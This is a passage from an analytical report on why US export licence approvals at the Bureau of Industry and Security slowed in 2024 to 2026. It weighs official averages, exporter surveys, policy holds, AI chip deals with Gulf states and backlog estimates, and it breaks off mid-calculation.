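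More accounts of Lutnick's management came out in November 2026, when the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips into China became a political scandal. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former Commerce Department officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under him and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. A further CBS report, quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), says that dozens of investigations had nearly stopped, and that interference from Lutnick and others so frustrated investigators in 2025 that they began passing cases to the FBI.

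Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026) relays a similar claim from the news site Axios that Lutnick was the main bottleneck for a policy meant to keep Nvidia chips from China. The administration disputes the claim.

These later stories concern investigations and a policy, not slow licenses. In each case the complaint is that Lutnick was too lenient on exports to China, whereas exporters complain that they can't get approvals. The stories make it more believable that decisions of all kinds waited for him, but they don't show how many license applications did, or for how long.

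### How a policy hold works

Senior officials can also delay a license application without reading it. In a policy hold, the licensing officer may know all about the product and the buyer but be unable to approve or deny the application because the policy isn't settled.

Meeks's proposal lists the statuses an application can have: received, on hold, referred to another department, signed off by a licensing officer, countersigned and validated. A hold can come early, as in February 2025, when BIS stopped sending new applications to other departments. It can also come late, after the officer and the other departments have finished their work. A late hold is harder for outsiders to recognize because the application looks almost finished.

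CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports a survey from early 2026 with 31 usable responses, mostly from large semiconductor and other technology firms. Several respondents said that applications for certain countries, mainly China, appeared to be held at the final approval stage until the leadership gave policy guidance. Exporters can see an application's status but have to guess the reason for a delay. CSIS also cautions that applications for China may involve harder security questions.

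The stage at which an application stalls can indicate the cause. A wait of weeks before an officer picks up the file suggests too few officers, while a wait after the officer has signed suggests a problem at a more senior level. The CSIS survey includes complaints of both kinds, including long waits before BIS assigns an officer, so it doesn't support only one explanation. CSIS itself concluded that the delays were consistent with a lack of capacity.

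Bloomberg's sources said the policy stays unsettled because the bureau's policy work had become part of trade and tariff negotiations, which led to reversed decisions and unclear directions for staff. Their main example was the Affiliates Rule, the measure against subsidiaries of listed companies that BIS suspended in the truce with China. They said career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement. The person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed this and the rest of their account. The war in Iran has also diverted senior officials' attention since late February 2026, according to the article in Transport Topics.

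During talks with Beijing, senior officials could leave an application undecided because approving it might give away something that negotiators wanted to trade, while denying it might provoke retaliation.

Mooney's remarks in June 2025 give this explanation some support from inside the bureau, though they concerned advisory opinions rather than licenses. In an advisory opinion, BIS tells a company how the rules apply to a planned transaction. According to Export Compliance Daily, Mooney said that opinions on advanced computing were slow partly because they touched on policy, and that the new leadership had brought many new clearance processes. He hoped that opinions would speed up now that an under secretary was in place.

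### Calls, meetings and well-connected lawyers

Several people told Bloomberg that when chip companies raise the delays with Kessler, he tells them to call him to have a license approved. Reinsch wrote for CSIS that the only reliable way to get action is for a senior company official to meet the under secretary in person. No company has described such a call or meeting on the record, and Bloomberg's article includes no denial of its sources' claim.

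Several firms in the CSIS survey had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where their applications stood. They were paying for information about their applications rather than for favorable decisions. Some respondents said BIS used to share this information routinely. CSIS argues that the practice puts smaller firms at a disadvantage. That seems likely, though 94% of the respondents came from large firms, so the survey can't show how small ones are coping.

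Meanwhile, companies had fewer of the usual ways to get information from BIS. In a February 2026 hearing, Kamlager-Dove said the bureau had ended its regular training sessions for industry, canceled the annual conference where it explains new controls to more than a thousand companies, and effectively shut down many of its technical advisory committees (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026)). Reinsch lists much the same changes. A company that once would have asked a licensing officer now has more reason to contact senior officials.

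If a phone call can release a license, the application was waiting for Kessler, not for an engineer to study it. But companies would naturally call about applications that had already cleared every other step, so even a reliable account of such calls wouldn't show how many of the others were held up for the same reason. The calls could also add to the delay, because each one takes time from Kessler, who by Reinsch's account already has to review every other application.

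## The administration's view that review is stricter and there is no abnormal backlog

The administration agrees with its critics that senior officials now control export licensing more closely, but regards this as an improvement. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg, in the article carried by Transport Topics, that BIS was taking "a nimble and hands-on approach" and that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" serious decisions ended when Trump took office.

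The administration made a fuller case in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 and in Kessler's testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026. It argues that before 2025, BIS approved sensitive exports too readily, even to companies on the Entity List, and imposed penalties so small that many businesses treated them as a cost of doing business. It says officials now examine applications properly and still processed about 30,500 of them in 2025 in an average of 62 days, well under the 90-day limit, despite a 43-day government shutdown. It attributes the drop in output partly to the shutdown and partly to exporters filing fewer applications, and adds that most chip sales to allies don't need a license. Kessler would rather have Congress judge BIS by its enforcement.

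Much of this is reasonable. A bureau that never refused anyone could issue licenses very quickly, and nobody thinks it should.

### Licenses for companies on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its charge that the Biden administration rubber-stamped licenses mainly on two numbers. It says the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the telecommunications firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. From April through December 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licenses for such companies, for unusual situations such as winding down operations in a sanctioned country.

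Comparing the totals exaggerates the fall, because one period is four years and the other is nine months. But the monthly rate still fell from about 44 licenses to fewer than two, a drop of 96%. The South China Morning Post's *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023) reports that BIS approved 192 licenses for listed Chinese companies between January and March 2022, or 64 a month, which is also far above the later rate.

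The fall is harder to interpret, because the annual report doesn't give the number of applications for listed companies in 2025 or the number that BIS denied. BIS may have approved only sixteen because it refused many after review, because it left many undecided, or because exporters stopped applying. BIS licenses are also generally valid for four years, so a supplier that got a Huawei license in 2022 could still have been using it in 2025 unless BIS had revoked it.

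The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) offers evidence on whether the earlier review was a rubber stamp. It covers applications from 2018 through 2023 that involved listed Chinese parties. BIS and the other departments approved 2,641 of the 3,934 applications and denied, revoked or returned the remaining third.

Outright denials were rare, however. In the first quarter of 2022, BIS denied only 19 of 242 applications, or 8%. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, stressed that figure when it released the data. The approval rate depends heavily on whether applications returned without action count as refusals. CSET found that including them lowers the rate for China as a whole by 20 percentage points.

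In *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended itself by saying that exporters know the policy for each listed company and mostly apply when they expect to succeed. According to WTTL, Kevin Wolf, the former senior BIS official, gave the same explanation for the bureau's often-quoted 98% approval rate, while Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term, called the rate "ridiculous". BIS also said that most of the licenses for listed companies covered low-technology goods. Some did, such as those for office furniture and exercise equipment for Huawei, but the South China Morning Post reported that 115 of the 192 licenses in one quarter of 2022 included controlled technology, which makes the bureau's claim less reassuring.

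The administration also leaves out its own part in this history. BIS put Huawei on the list in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, both in Trump's first term, and adopted case-by-case review policies for the two companies in the same years. Between November 9, 2020, and April 20, 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses for Huawei and 188 for SMIC, about 70% and 90% of the applications it received, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). Trump was president for the first ten weeks of that period. The 2,641 approvals through 2023 exceed the total that BIS now attributes to Biden's whole term, so if the two counts use similar definitions, several hundred of them probably came under Trump. Biden's officials could have tightened the policies they inherited, as McCaul urged, so both administrations bear some responsibility.

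None of this has much to do with a routine sale to Canada or Japan. Biden's 2,100 licenses come to about 525 a year, and BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in 2023, so refusing nearly all such licenses would affect fewer than 2% of applications. Stricter review could delay other applicants only if BIS applied it to them too, as Desai's "hands-on approach" perhaps implies. To defend that, the administration would need to show that closer review of ordinary applications had caught exports that should be stopped, and it hasn't published figures showing this.

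### How strict the new policy is

The annual report does show that BIS tightened some controls. In September 2025, BIS ended an arrangement that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China receive American equipment without individual licenses. It also added 142 parties to the Entity List during the year. Ending the arrangement presumably led to new applications, and so to more work for the administration's own licensing staff.

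The policy became looser in other areas. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts its restriction of Nvidia's H20 among its achievements for 2025, although it began licensing the chip for China that August. In January 2026 it eased its review of the more powerful H200. By July 2026 it had approved roughly $10 billion in H200 licenses for China, though Kessler told the House committee that very few of the chips had shipped, according to Legis1 (2026).

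BIS had also added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures reported by S&P Global (2026). When a Republican member asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement, Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". That position is fair, but it doesn't support the claim that BIS has become stricter. Licensing has become more permissive for the Chinese buyers of some very sensitive chips.

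### The legal limit, the shutdown and fewer applications

BIS calls the 90-day limit a "statutory benchmark". The limit comes from an executive order, but the label is defensible because the April 2026 U.S. House bill describes that order as codified in the Export Control Reform Act.

An average of 62 days can include many applications that took more than 90 days, so the comparison is weaker than the label suggests. More than half of the exporters in the small CSIS survey reported average waits of over 180 days.

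The average also does not show whether there is a backlog. That would require the number of applications awaiting a decision, which the BIS annual report does not include. In her July 2026 letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the number of applications received as well as the number processed. The only other support for the claim that there is no backlog is the statement of the unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg.

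The shutdown is a better excuse for some of the delay. It slowed reviews at Commerce and the other departments, and Kessler could hardly have prevented it. It can help explain why BIS processed fewer applications over the whole of 2025 and why waits were long that winter. But it came in the last quarter of the year, after the complaints that started the dispute. The chip industry's 76-day average covers the first half of the year, and Reuters reported thousands of stalled applications on August 1.

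The reported 15% fall in applications would also reduce output, but if anything it should have shortened the wait for the remaining exporters, unless the bureau's capacity shrank by as much or more. The unnamed person gave no reason for the fall. Some companies may have needed fewer licenses. Others may have put off applying when they heard that BIS had frozen new applications, in which case the delays would have partly caused the fall.

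### Why a license for an ally might take longer

Few chip sales to allies need a license, so the licenses in the industry's figures are mostly for unusual cases, which should take longer to review. Seventy-six days does not seem excessive for checking a part that could be used in missiles or a blacklisted buyer.

This is probably the administration's best point about allies, but a narrow requirement limits how many exporters have to wait, not how long each one waits. Missile parts and blacklisted buyers were already hard cases in 2023. To explain a longer wait, the administration would have to show that cases have become harder since then or that reviewers now find more problems with them. Either may be true, but the administration has offered no evidence for them.

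### The agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

The administration chose to regulate large sales of AI chips to the Gulf in a way that takes more work for each license. The Biden administration had planned to cap the number of advanced chips going to many countries. Kessler replaced those caps with confidential conditions for individual licenses, including those under the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

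With a standard rule, BIS writes the conditions once, and an exporter that meets them can ship without applying or expect a fairly predictable review. When officials set conditions case by case, they have to check who owns each buyer, how it protects its data centers and who will use the computing power, then settle terms that the exporter, the buyer and the other departments can accept. Because the terms are confidential, the next company can't copy them into its own application.

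This approach lets BIS demand more from a risky buyer without punishing every other buyer in the same country. Nikakhtar, now a partner at the law firm Wiley Rein, told Bloomberg that the conditions were stricter than the caps and that the move had "threaded the needle in such a beautiful way". She has known Kessler for more than a decade and called him "a patriot".

In 2024 Nikakhtar criticized case-by-case review because it had historically led to approval rates above 90%, and she gave the licenses for Huawei as an example, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected* (2024). That criticism is compatible with her current view if her concern is how demanding the conditions are. But outsiders can't check the Gulf conditions, so they have to take her word and the administration's that these are stricter.

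In July 2026, BIS replaced part of this arrangement with something closer to a standard rule (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). UAE government agencies, listed American AI companies and two Emirati companies, which Steptoe identifies as G42 and Core42, can now receive AI chips without a license. The two Emirati companies must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status. BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Other companies in the UAE can apply to BIS for approval case by case, so officials will do the difficult review once for each company instead of once for each license.

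BIS expects the rule to eliminate only about 50 applications a year, a figure that includes military and other goods as well as chips. Even if each took ten times as long as an ordinary application, they would amount to less than 2% of the bureau's workload in 2025. The Gulf deals therefore can't have added enough applications to slow licensing much, but they could have held up other chip licenses by occupying the senior officials and semiconductor specialists who handle both.

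### Enforcement as the measure of success

Kessler made enforcement a priority well before he had to defend an annual report. In March 2025 he called for "a massive increase in enforcement", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). At the July 2026 hearing he invited Congress to judge him and the bureau by their enforcement, according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS’s New Enforcement KPI* (2026).

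By that measure, 2025 was a much better year than 2024. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million to $324 million, and indictments from 112 to 162. But penalties in 2024 were low. In April 2023, BIS had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for shipments to Huawei (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC*, 2023). That fine alone was nearly three times the $108 million in administrative penalties that BIS imposed in all of 2025. The rise in indictments is more convincing, because a single large case can't account for it. The increase in penalties has also continued, with BIS fining the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million in early 2026.

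Enforcement and licensing mostly involve different companies, though. A large fine for an illegal shipment may deter smugglers, but it doesn't help a company waiting for an answer on its license application. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement while engaging less with industry. BIS can point out that its Office of Exporter Services answered 35,516 phone calls and emails in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before, but it doesn't say how many came from exporters asking what had happened to their applications.

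## Whether approval times doubled

The claim that approval times doubled compares two averages that cover different exports. The first, 38 days, is for every application that BIS finished in fiscal 2023. The second, 76 days, is the chip industry's own average for licenses to allies in the first half of 2025. The bureau's average for all applications rose 63%, from 38 days to 62, by 2025. Nearly all of that increase had happened by 2024, but technology companies report a much worse slowdown since then than the official average shows.

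### The available figures

The 38-day figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* and includes the time applications spent at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives averages for calendar years 2024 and 2025.

Older averages appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* and *FY 2022 Annual Report*, both still available. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarized the fiscal 2020 report in *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise* and the fiscal 2021 report in *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. Export Law Blog's *We're from BIS and We're Here to Help You* (2015) took its figures for 2010 and 2014 from a data portal that the bureau had just opened.

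BIS does not seem to have published an average for 2026. Kessler gave neither a processing time nor a count of pending applications in his prepared testimony to Congress in July. The only numbers for 2026 come from two surveys of exporters, the CSIS survey and one that Zheng reports for the US-China Business Council, a trade group, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*.

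| Period | What the figure covers | Wait | Applications processed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001 | All finished applications | 40 days on average | not given | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Fiscal 2002 | All finished applications | 39 days | 10,767 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2010 | All finished applications | 31 days | about 22,000 | Export Law Blog |
| 2014 | All finished applications | 23 days | about 31,000 | Export Law Blog |
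| Fiscal 2020 | All finished applications | 23 days | 37,895 | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| Fiscal 2021 | All finished applications | 26 days | 41,446 | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| Fiscal 2022 | All finished applications | 37 days | 40,765 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Fiscal 2022 | Applications for China | about 77 days | not given | South China Morning Post |
| Fiscal 2023 | All finished applications | 38 days | 37,943 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
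| Calendar 2024 | All finished applications | 60 days | not given | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Calendar 2025 | All finished applications | 62 days | about 30,500 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| First half of 2025 | Chip association members' licenses to allies | 76 days | not given | Transport Topics |
| January to March 2026 | 31 technology exporters, each giving its own average | 56% above 180 days | not applicable | CSIS |
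| July 2026 | 31 companies that trade with China | 66% had licenses pending for three months or more | not applicable | Zheng |

### Why 76 days and 38 days are hard to compare

The Semiconductor Industry Association compiled the 76-day average from its members, which include Intel, AMD, ASML and dozens of others. Transport Topics reports that the average covers older-generation chips and "cutting-edge circuits" bound for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, so it isn't limited to AI chips, most of which can go to ordinary buyers in those countries without a license. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the older chips were all going to allies. Transport Topics doesn't report how many applications the average includes, or whether the association started counting when a company filed or when BIS registered the application.

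The 38-day average covers a very different set of goods. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 12,328 applications for military items that the State Department used to control, 6,107 for firearms and related goods, and 670 for spacecraft and their parts. Together these were about half of all applications. The top destinations for the military items, by value, were Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, the same three countries the article names, and BIS approved 92% of those applications. So the 38-day average includes a lot of trade with close allies that is unrelated to chips, and much of it was probably routine.

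The mix of applications can greatly affect the average wait. In fiscal 2002, applications that BIS decided alone took 11 days on average, and those it referred to other departments took 44. BIS referred 86% of applications, so the overall average was 39 days. An average of only the referred applications would therefore have been longer than the official one, even without a slowdown.

Differences between destinations can be even larger. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau under Biden, said that applications for China took about 77 days on average, against about 40 for all cases, according to the South China Morning Post. Both figures are for the same year, and they differ by nearly as much as the two in the claim about doubling. Such figures are easy to mix up. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* gives an average processing time of 79 days for fiscal 2022, while the bureau's own figure for all applications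 that year is 37. The CSET passage is about approval rates for China, so its 79-day figure is presumably for China too.

Checking whether the chip industry's waits for licenses to export to allies doubled requires the same companies' 2023 average for the same kinds of licenses, which the association doesn't appear to have released. Its members' 76-day wait was about 23% above the official average for 2025. If their licenses for allies were also 23% slower than average in 2023, they took about 47 days then, and the wait has grown by 63%, as the official average has. If they took 38 days in 2023, the wait has doubled. If licenses for allies were approved faster than those for other destinations in 2023, the wait has more than doubled.

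The increase seems most likely to have been somewhat less than a doubling, though this is a guess. The few chip sales to allies that need a license were probably slower than average in 2023 too. Still, 76 days is a long wait for an ally, about the same as Estevez reported for China in 2022.

### Most of the official rise came before 2025

The official average rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024, when Biden was president, and 62 in calendar 2025. Critics of the current leadership tend to leave out the 2024 figure. Senator Warren's letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, calls 62 days "a stark increase" from 38, and Zheng makes the same comparison. Neither mentions the 60-day average, although the annual report gives it in the same sentence as the 62.

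The 60-day figure for 2024 warrants some caution. The Trump administration published it in a passage arguing that 2025 was a normal year, and a high figure for 2024 supports that argument. In July 2026 Warren was still asking for the separate annual report on 2024, which might have allowed a check. BIS also switched from fiscal years to calendar years between the two reports, so no published average covers October through December 2023.

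The firearms pause that began in 2023 could also have made 2024 look unusually slow. Firearms were 16% of applications in fiscal 2023. When BIS decided the applications it had held, their long waits would have counted toward the average for the year of the decision. If those waits raised the 60-day average much, ordinary applications moved faster in 2024 than the average suggests, and more of the slowdown in ordinary licensing happened in 2025. The annual report doesn't break the average down by product, so the size of this effect is unknown.

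By historical standards, 38 days was already slow. The average fell from 40 days in fiscal 2001 to 23 in 2014, even as the number of applications nearly tripled, and it was 23 again in fiscal 2020. It then jumped from 26 to 37 days in fiscal 2022, although BIS processed slightly fewer applications than the year before. The 2025 average of 62 days is the highest official average in the table. It is nearly three times the 2020 average but only about one and a half times the 2001 average, so how bad the slowdown looks depends heavily on the starting year.

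Under the legal timetable, an application on which the departments agree should take no more than 39 days, not counting days when the clock is stopped. The average in fiscal 2023 was just within that limit, and only 614 applications, or 1.6%, went to the Operating Committee because of a dispute. An average of 62 days is 23 days over the limit. Unless disputes or clock stoppages have become far more common, many undisputed applications must now be running late.

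BIS's responses to product classification requests, which are due in 14 days, slowed much more, and also began slowing before 2025. The average response took 44 days in fiscal 2019, 60 in 2021, 141 in 2022 and 201 in 2023, while the number of requests grew only from 3,258 to 3,700. The official processing time for a license excludes this wait. In fiscal 2023, a company that needed a classification and then a license would have waited about 239 days if each step took the average time, but the official figure for its license would have been 38 days. The bureau's fiscal 2025 report gives no average for classifications.

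### What exporters reported in two surveys

The CSIS survey ran from January to March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association and two other trade associations sent it to their members and asked for one response per company, from the head of trade compliance or someone similar. CSIS recorded 41 responses, but 10 stopped after the screening questions, which left 31. About two-thirds were in the chip industry, and 77% had more than ten years' experience with BIS licensing. The associations did not pay for the survey or design the questions.

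Of the respondents, 56% said their licenses took over 180 days on average. A third gave averages between 300 and 390 days, and only 22% gave averages within the 90-day limit. These percentages are consistent with 27 responses, which would mean that 15 firms averaged over 180 days, including nine at 300 or more, and six were within the limit. When asked about the previous 12 months, 78% said reviews had become slower, and 67% said they had become significantly slower.

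Companies that listed China as a primary market had a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others. The first group had 20 companies and the second only seven, so one or two different answers could have changed the lower median a lot. The 210 days is the median of the average waits that companies gave for their licenses in general, and CSIS could not separate allied destinations from China, so it does not measure the wait for a license to China. Still, even the companies that did not list China as a primary market had a median wait more than twice the official average.

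CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences were more likely to respond. The survey also counts every company equally, regardless of how many applications it filed, and it took place soon after the 43-day government shutdown. It therefore can't show what share of American exporters wait more than 180 days, but it is better evidence that some large, experienced companies do. Self-selection could explain why nine such firms responded, but their 300-day waits were real unless they misremembered or exaggerated them.

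The survey doesn't necessarily contradict the official average. If a tenth of the applications finished in 2025 took 200 days on average, the rest would have to average about 47 days for the overall average to be 62. Technology companies could be facing severe delays while exporters of rifle scopes and aircraft parts notice only modest ones.

The US-China Business Council ran a quick survey in July 2026. It also had 31 respondents, mainly in technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare, and some companies may have answered both surveys. Zheng reports that 66% had had licenses pending for at least three months and 31% for one to two years. Long review times were the most common complaint, from 95% of the companies, and 71% had had delays with licenses for China specifically.

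These percentages count companies with at least one long-pending application, so they don't show the average wait. A company with a hundred prompt approvals and one application stuck since the spring would count among the 66%. Some applications pending for three months may also be on time under the regulations, because the clock can stop. The 31% is stronger evidence of missed deadlines, since an application could wait a year and still be within the limit only in very unusual circumstances. However, an application that had been pending for close to two years in July 2026 would date from the Biden administration, so some of these waits may have begun before the current leadership took over.

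The Council also asked how long comparable licenses took before this administration, and 56% of the companies said one to three months. That agrees with the 77-day average for China in fiscal 2022 and suggests that 38 days was never normal for these exporters. The survey offers the closest available comparison of the same kind of license before and after the change of president, but it probably overstates the slowdown. Companies were comparing applications that were still pending, which are bound to include the slowest ones, with their memory of licenses that had been approved.

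Both surveys conflict with the official figures for 2025. BIS reports that its average rose by only two days that year, while two-thirds of the companies in the CSIS survey describe a significant slowdown over roughly the same period. Part of the gap is probably due to which companies chose to answer, and how BIS calculates its average could also contribute.

### What an average of finished applications leaves out

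BIS publishes the average processing time for applications it has processed. The average excludes pending applications, however old, because they don't yet have a final processing time.

Suppose an office receives ten applications on October 1. It decides eight of them in 30 days each and puts the other two on hold. At the end of December it reports an average of 30 days, which excludes the two applications that have been waiting for three months. The next year it receives eight more applications and decides each in 30 days. It also decides the two old ones, 300 days after receiving them, so its average for that year is 84 days. The annual averages make the office look much slower in the second year, even though the delays began in the first year and the office cleared them in the second.

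The same thing can happen at BIS. If it stops deciding a type of application that usually takes a long time, such as those for China, the slow cases drop out of the published average, which can then fall for as long as the hold lasts. This may be one reason the average hardly moved in 2025 even though BIS froze new applications early in the year. Frozen applications that it decided before December would have raised the 2025 average, but those still waiting at the end of the year would not affect the average until BIS decided them.

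Applications that BIS returns without action can shorten the average too. In fiscal 2023 it returned 4,998 applications this way, or 13%. Some of the applicants didn't need a license, but others had to correct something and file again. If BIS returns an application after 40 days and approves the corrected version 40 days later, the company has waited at least 80 days for its license, but BIS counts two applications of 40 days each in its statistics.

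None of this proves that the true wait in 2025 was much longer than 62 days, but the average leaves out the applications that exporters complain about most.

### How many applications were pending

Outsiders can only estimate how many applications are awaiting a decision. If a hospital admits 10 patients a day and each stays for three days, it will have about 30 patients at any time. For licenses, the number pending is roughly the number of applications per day multiplied by the average wait in days:

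- Fiscal 2023: 37,943 ÷ 365 × 38 = about 3,950
- Calendar 2025: 30,500 ÷ 365 × 62 = about 5,200

By this estimate, the number of pending applications grew by 31% although BIS was processing a fifth fewer.

The calculation assumes that about as many applications arrive each day as BIS finishes, and that those still waiting will take about as long as the finished ones did. It works fairly well when both are true. In 2012 the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses exports of weapons and other military goods, published monthly figures for cases closed, cases still open and average processing time. It closed about 236 cases a day that year, taking a little under 19 days on average. Multiplying these gives an estimate of about 4,400 open cases, about 8% more than the actual month-end average of 4,063.

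BIS was much less steady than that in 2025, the year of its freeze and the government shutdown. Two people told Bloomberg that the number of applications processed fell by roughly 25% from 2024. If that is right, BIS finished about 40,700 applications in 2024, compared with 30,500 in 2025. If it also received about 40,700 in 2024, and the number received then fell by 15%, as the person familiar with the bureau said, it received about 34,600 in 2025. Pending applications would then have increased by about 4,100 during the year.

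That increase is sensitive to rounding, and shrinks to about 1,900 if the number processed fell by 20% instead of 25%. It would also be smaller if BIS had spent 2024 working through older applications, including the firearms ones it had held. But if the 25% figure is right, BIS would have had to finish about 4,800 more applications in 2024 than it received to avoid any increase. That would be a lot, considering that it processed only 6,107 firearms applications in all of fiscal 2023. So the 15% fall, which the person offered as a reason for the lower output, makes it harder to believe that the backlog wasn't growing.

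The simple estimate leaves out applications on hold, because they add nothing to the number processed or to the average wait. It therefore goes down when BIS stops finishing applications. For 2024, with 40,700 applications and an average of 60 days, it gives about 6,700 pending, which would mean that the number fell to 5,200 in 2025. The 2025 figure is probably too low, and the number waiting at the end of that year could have been thousands higher.

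## What caused the delay

The official average licensing time rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024. The suspension of licensing and the wave of departures from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot have caused that rise, because both date from early 2025. The administration attributes the delay to the shutdown and to closer review by Trump's appointees, but these also came after the rise.

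### The rise in 2024

The increase seems to have happened during 2024. Thea Kendler, who then ran Export Administration, gave the Senate Banking Committee average processing times for calendar 2023 in her *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2024). Applications for China, 11% of the total, took about 92 days and all others about 31, which works out to an overall average of 38 days, the same as in fiscal 2023. By late February 2024, companies and universities were complaining to BIS about long timelines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trade Group Presents Export Compliance, Enforcement Challenges to BIS* (2024).

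The number of applications doesn't explain the delay. If the reported 25% fall in 2025 is right, BIS processed about as many applications in 2024 as in fiscal 2022, when processing took an average of 37 days.

New controls seem very unlikely to have caused the delay simply by adding slow applications. In October 2023 BIS tightened its chip rules, extended them to more countries and began requiring licenses for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Applications under these rules are presumably slow. But if they took 92 days, as those for China did, and all others still took 31, the slow ones would have had to grow from 11% of the total to 48% to raise the average to 60 days. Applications for China had fallen by 10.7% between 2022 and 2023.

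Reviews of China cases also took longer, rising from about 76 days in 2021 to 92 in 2023. Kendler defended the slower pace, saying that the agencies put thorough review of intelligence ahead of speed. This gives some support to the argument that careful review takes longer, though the support comes from the administration that BIS now accuses of rubber-stamping. However, the extra 16 days on China cases would have added less than two days to the overall average.

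The firearms pause probably mattered more. BIS announced it on October 27, 2023, for 90 days, but Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Months Away From Addressing Firearm Licensing Pause, Trade Group Says* (2024) reported that it was still running in April. The new firearms rule did not take effect until May 30, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Firearms Licensing Requirements* (2024), so an application filed on the first day of the pause would have waited 216 days for it.

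At the fiscal 2023 rate, exporters would have filed about 3,600 firearms applications in those 216 days. If BIS held them all until May 30, they would have waited 108 days on average, adding nearly ten days to the average processing time for all applications BIS finished in 2024. The actual effect could be larger if BIS was slow to clear the held applications afterwards. But it was probably smaller, because the pause exempted government buyers and a group of mostly allied countries, and some exporters must have stopped applying.

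That pause was a policy hold, so BIS was already using the practice under Biden that exporters blame on the current leadership. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Been Stalling New Firearm Export Licenses for Months* (2023) reports that BIS had also been holding firearms applications for Peru, Ecuador and Guatemala since about August 2023 without announcing it. Kevin Wolf, who left BIS in 2017, said that officials facing a difficult policy issue "would just let things sit for a while", and that BIS had been missing its deadlines for years. William Reinsch, who served under Clinton, said indefinite holds "happened all the time" on sensitive cases, though he considered them a management failure.

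Several other changes were probably too small to matter much:

- **Disputes:** The Operating Committee reviewed 446 cases in fiscal 2022 and 614 in fiscal 2023. BIS also told GAO that in 2023 it agreed to take certain disagreements over license conditions to dispute resolution instead of removing the conditions itself, and that such disputes lengthen processing. But if disputes had doubled in 2024 and each had added the full 51 days that the timetable allows, the average would have risen by less than a day.
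- **Referrals to other departments:** Going from the 86% of applications that BIS referred in fiscal 2002 to 100% would add about five days. No recent figures show whether anything like this happened.
- **Fewer easy cases:** In April 2024 BIS removed most license requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom, which presumably took some quick approvals out of the average. If those two countries had accounted for a tenth of applications, at 15 days each, losing half of them would have raised the average by about a day.

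The largest of these estimates, including those for the firearms pause and slower China reviews, add up to about 19 of the 22 days. It's unlikely that every cause had its full estimated effect, so a good part of the 2024 rise remains unexplained.

### Automated screening

In October 2024 BIS began using software to check the foreign companies named in license applications against government intelligence. Before that, analysts did this by hand for a small fraction of applications, 629 in fiscal 2023. *BIS Touts Automated Screening Tool in Use Since October 2024* (Miller, 2025), the freight company Expeditors' summary of officials' remarks, reports that the software screened 17,500 applications in less than six months. At that pace it covered most of the applications BIS received.

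The screening system started too late to explain much of the 60-day average for 2024. An application filed after it started could count toward that average only if BIS finished it by December 31, so it could have waited three months at most. More screening could easily lengthen waits, though, because somebody has to read whatever the software finds.

Screening could have slowed reviews in 2025. Miller reports that BIS denied or returned 18% to 20% of the screened applications, compared with a usual 1%. The 1% can't be the rate for the whole bureau, which denied or returned 15% of all applications in fiscal 2023, so the increase was probably a few percentage points. Even that modestly supports the administration's claim that closer review finds more problems, although the Biden administration introduced the screening system. A returned application also counts as finished, so screening could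 have reduced the published average even if some companies waited longer.

### Why BIS processed fewer licenses in 2025

The administration's explanation, that exporters filed 15% fewer applications and the government shut down for 43 days, works better for output than for waiting times. If BIS processed 85% as many applications as before on each open day, and was open for 322 days out of 365, its output would be:

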